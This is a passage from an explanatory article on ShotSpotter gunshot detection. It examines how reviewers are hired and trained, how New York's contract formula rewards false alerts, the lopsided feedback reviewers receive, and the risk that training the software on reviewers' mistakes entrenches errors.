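The debate in 2026 still lacks tests that use controlled firing and blind review. The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026) reports the objection that a University of Chicago study critical of the technology did not look at gunshots. Chicago, which stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago, is revising plans for a new gunshot detection trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026). The city could require such tests before buying anything.

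### Reviewers on the vendor's payroll

Before 2011, local police and dispatchers reviewed the sounds. Central reviewers get far more practice and can apply the same standard in every city. The company says it likes to hire former soldiers and police officers because they know firearms, and musicians because they tend to have a good ear. Trainees listen to hundreds of recordings, and some visit rifle ranges. Max found job advertisements for people with a year's experience, preferably in a call centre, and court testimony that on-the-job training lasted two to six weeks. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charge that its reviewers lack specialised training.

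Their employer's contracts may matter more than their backgrounds. New York's contract requires a score of at least 90% on this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + known shootings without an alert)

False alerts carry no penalty and even raise the company's score, because they count as alerts sent. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 known shootings, so it scored 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if fireworks had triggered all of them. If the company falls short too often, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough.

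The formula also makes the system look better at detecting shootings than it may be. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known shootings without an alert, which the formula turns into a score of 88%. But all 213 were confirmed shootings, and most of the 1,518 alerts probably were not. If police confirmed 20% of the alerts, the highest rate in the months the auditors sampled, the system caught about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 59%. Better reviewers could have prevented at most 57 of those misses, which reviewers or the software wrongly dismissed. The microphones failed to detect the other 156.

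There is no proof that the contract changes what individual reviewers decide, and they may never have seen it. But one customer did influence their instructions. A section of the instructions titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind" explains that the New York police wanted a definite yes or no, not alerts marked "probable gunfire". The instructions say this makes reviewers decisive and accurate. Experts told the Associated Press that it could push reviewers to call doubtful sounds gunshots, particularly under time pressure. It could also lead them to dismiss such sounds. Either way, officers no longer learn that the reviewer was unsure.

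SoundThinking says it is "absolutely false" that it has no contractual liability for false alerts. Other cities' contracts may differ from New York's. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller's office repeated that the city's contract rewards over-reporting. Then-Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register an extension, mainly on the grounds that it broke the city's purchasing rules. The police department's February 2026 policy still describes the system as operating.

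### Mistakes reviewers never hear about

A ShotSpotter reviewer can learn that an alert was false only if officers establish what made the noise, their department tells the company, and the company tells the reviewer. Chicago's 27 notices in a year suggest that this rarely happens. An officer who finds nothing usually can't say what the noise was, and has little reason to report it.

Missed shootings are much easier to notice than false alerts, because there may be a victim or a 911 call. New York police tell the company immediately when they learn of one. Reviewers may therefore hear about many of the gunshots they wrongly dismissed but very few of the fireworks they wrongly accepted. A reviewer who is corrected only for dismissing gunshots will probably learn to accept more doubtful sounds.

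The public may also become less of a check on alerts over time. The Chicago inspector general cites a St. Louis study that found about 30% fewer 911 calls reporting gunfire after the city installed ShotSpotter. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones will alert police, police lose one of their main ways of confirming an alert.

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the software. Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, has said that "real-world feedback loops from humans" improve its classifications. If that means training the software on reviewers' decisions, a firework that a reviewer mistakes for a gunshot becomes a training example of a gunshot. The software's classifications would then match the reviewers' more often without either becoming more accurate. Planting clips of known gunshots and fireworks among the live sounds would give both some correct answers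 to learn from.
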